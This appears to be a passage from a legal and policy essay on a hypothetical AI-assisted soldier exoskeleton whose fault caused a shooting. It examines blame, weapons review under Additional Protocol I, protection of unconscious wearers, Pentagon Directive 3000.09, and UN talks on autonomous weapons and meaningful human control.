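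The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car shows how blame can fall on the operator. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. American safety investigators found that the operator had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety management and its oversight of operators. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, but she was the only one held criminally liable.

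In experiments by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), people judged hypothetical crashes in cars that a human and a machine controlled together. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Members of an inquiry have more evidence than these participants did, but they may start with the same intuition.

A soldier in a suit would be easy to blame for a wrongful shooting, because his finger would have been on the trigger and an investigator needs no engineering knowledge to fault him for that. Finding a fault in the suit's neural network could take months and might require the manufacturer's help. An army could reduce the bias toward blaming the soldier by giving investigators from outside the unit and the manufacturer access to the suit's records, and by requiring them to examine the suit before they decide whether to charge him.

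### Is the suit a weapon?

A legal review before the suit entered service might have prevented the shooting. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its own weapons.

Whether a suit needs such a review depends on what it does. A back support for lifting shells is equipment, like a boot, while a frame with a gun mounted on it is plainly part of a weapon. The checkpoint suit falls between them, because its designers meant it to protect its wearer, but it moves the arm that points the rifle. *Soldier 2.0* (2016), by the legal scholars Heather Harrison Dinniss and Jann Kleffner, examines how weapons law applies to technologies that enhance soldiers. It separates the soldier, who remains a person with legal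 rights and duties, from the technology that may need review. For a suit, reviewing the technology together with the rifle makes the most sense, since neither is dangerous to bystanders in this way without the other.

A review would probably not ban using the suit with a rifle. The law forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, and a rifle that occasionally misfires can still be aimed. But reviewers could attach conditions, such as barring the suit from jerking either arm while the safety catch is off. The soldier's arms would then lose the suit's protection when he is most likely to be fighting. This might still be the right choice, because a cut arm is usually less harmful than a stray bullet in a crowd.

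### When the wearer is unconscious

Suppose the man with the knife reaches the soldier and knocks him out. Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, an enemy may not attack someone who is unconscious or otherwise incapacitated by wounds or sickness and so cannot defend himself. The protection lasts only while he "abstains from any hostile act and does not attempt to escape".

If the suit keeps firing after the soldier passes out, he could be seen as still protected from attack because an unconscious man performs no acts, or as not defenceless because a machine is defending him. The second reading is more practical, since the enemy can't be expected to hold their fire while the suit shoots at them. They may shoot to stop the attack, but the case for sparing him is much stronger if they can see that he is unconscious and can disable the gun without killing him.

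The case is less clear when the suit moves its wearer without firing. A suit might walk an unconscious soldier back to his own lines. To an enemy 200 metres away, he would look like a soldier changing position, and so a lawful target. Article 41 protects people whom the enemy recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. By walking him, the suit would hide the unconsciousness that entitles him to that protection. Lowering him to the ground would make his condition easier to see, but it might leave him in the line of fire.

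Armies should therefore make sure that a suit cannot fire once its wearer loses consciousness. They might also have the suit display a signal that the wearer is out of action, but that would work only if enemies trusted it. Soldiers who kill or injure someone by pretending to be incapacitated commit perfidy, a violation of the laws of war. If a suit showed the signal by mistake and then resumed firing, nobody would have intended to deceive, but enemies would learn to ignore the signal even when the next wearer really was incapacitated.

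### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgement suits every situation.

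Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets on its own. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case where this boundary is unclear. A commander sends drones against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is uncertain whether the commander selected those targets, or whether he would be responsible for an unlawful strike on one of them.

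The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons has never required a "human in the loop", though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, points out that the phrase did not appear in Pentagon policy. The directive did not ban autonomous weapons, but it required most of them to pass a demanding review by senior officials.

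On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego). In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new version shortened testing or limited human judgement. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether a new version is in force, so the provisions described here are those of January 2023.

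Other American documents differ on the human role. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance from April 2026 that envisages AI starting actions while people monitor it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. A Senate committee has approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would make the standard harder for a future administration to drop, but it would not make the standard more precise.

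### The UN talks and meaningful human control

International rules are further off. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on these weapons and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

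Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quotes Brazil's ambassador as saying that technology is moving faster than diplomacy.

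Many supporters of a treaty want it to require "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 popularised from 2013. Britain's defence ministry also uses it, while NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) defined the phrase more exactly, with two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

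The checkpoint suit fails the first condition because it did not respond to the soldier's reason for keeping his rifle pointed away from the woman. It might meet the second if an officer who understood the fault approved the suit. The soldier's presence in the suit does not by itself satisfy either condition.

### Do these rules reach a suit?

According to its official summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* is meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The death at the checkpoint fits that description well. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so it probably would not cover a protective suit. The table compares this suit with others that could do more. Its last column uses the definition in News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), which covers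 weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions.

| What the suit does | Under Directive 3000.09 | Under rules for autonomous weapons like those in the UN talks |
|---|---|---|
| Jerks the arm away from a threat | Probably outside it | Outside them |
| Turns the rifle towards a person the soldier has chosen | Probably a semi-autonomous weapon | Probably outside them |
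| Turns the rifle towards a person the software has chosen, and leaves the trigger to the soldier | Unclear, but probably semi-autonomous | Probably outside them |
| Chooses a target and fires while the soldier is unconscious | Autonomous weapon | Covered |

When the software has chosen the target, the soldier is still formally in the loop because the weapon does not fire until he pulls the trigger. But he may have half a second to judge a person whom the machine has already placed in his sights. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* notes that "in the loop" is not an agreed legal category, and that real control depends partly on whether an operator can intervene in time. Under a test based only on who pulled the trigger, this soldier would count as fully in control.

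*Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the directive to the software that directs weapons. At one point it suggests covering any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include the checkpoint suit. But its formal definition still requires the agent to select and engage targets, which would exclude the suit.

The Pentagon could address the problem better with a narrower change. It could keep its definition of an autonomous weapon but apply the directive's testing requirements to any device that can move a limb holding a weapon. Engineers would then have to test the suit with a rifle in the wearer's hands and stand-ins for bystanders nearby. Testing the suit alone could show that it saves the arm from the knife, but not where the rifle ends up pointing.
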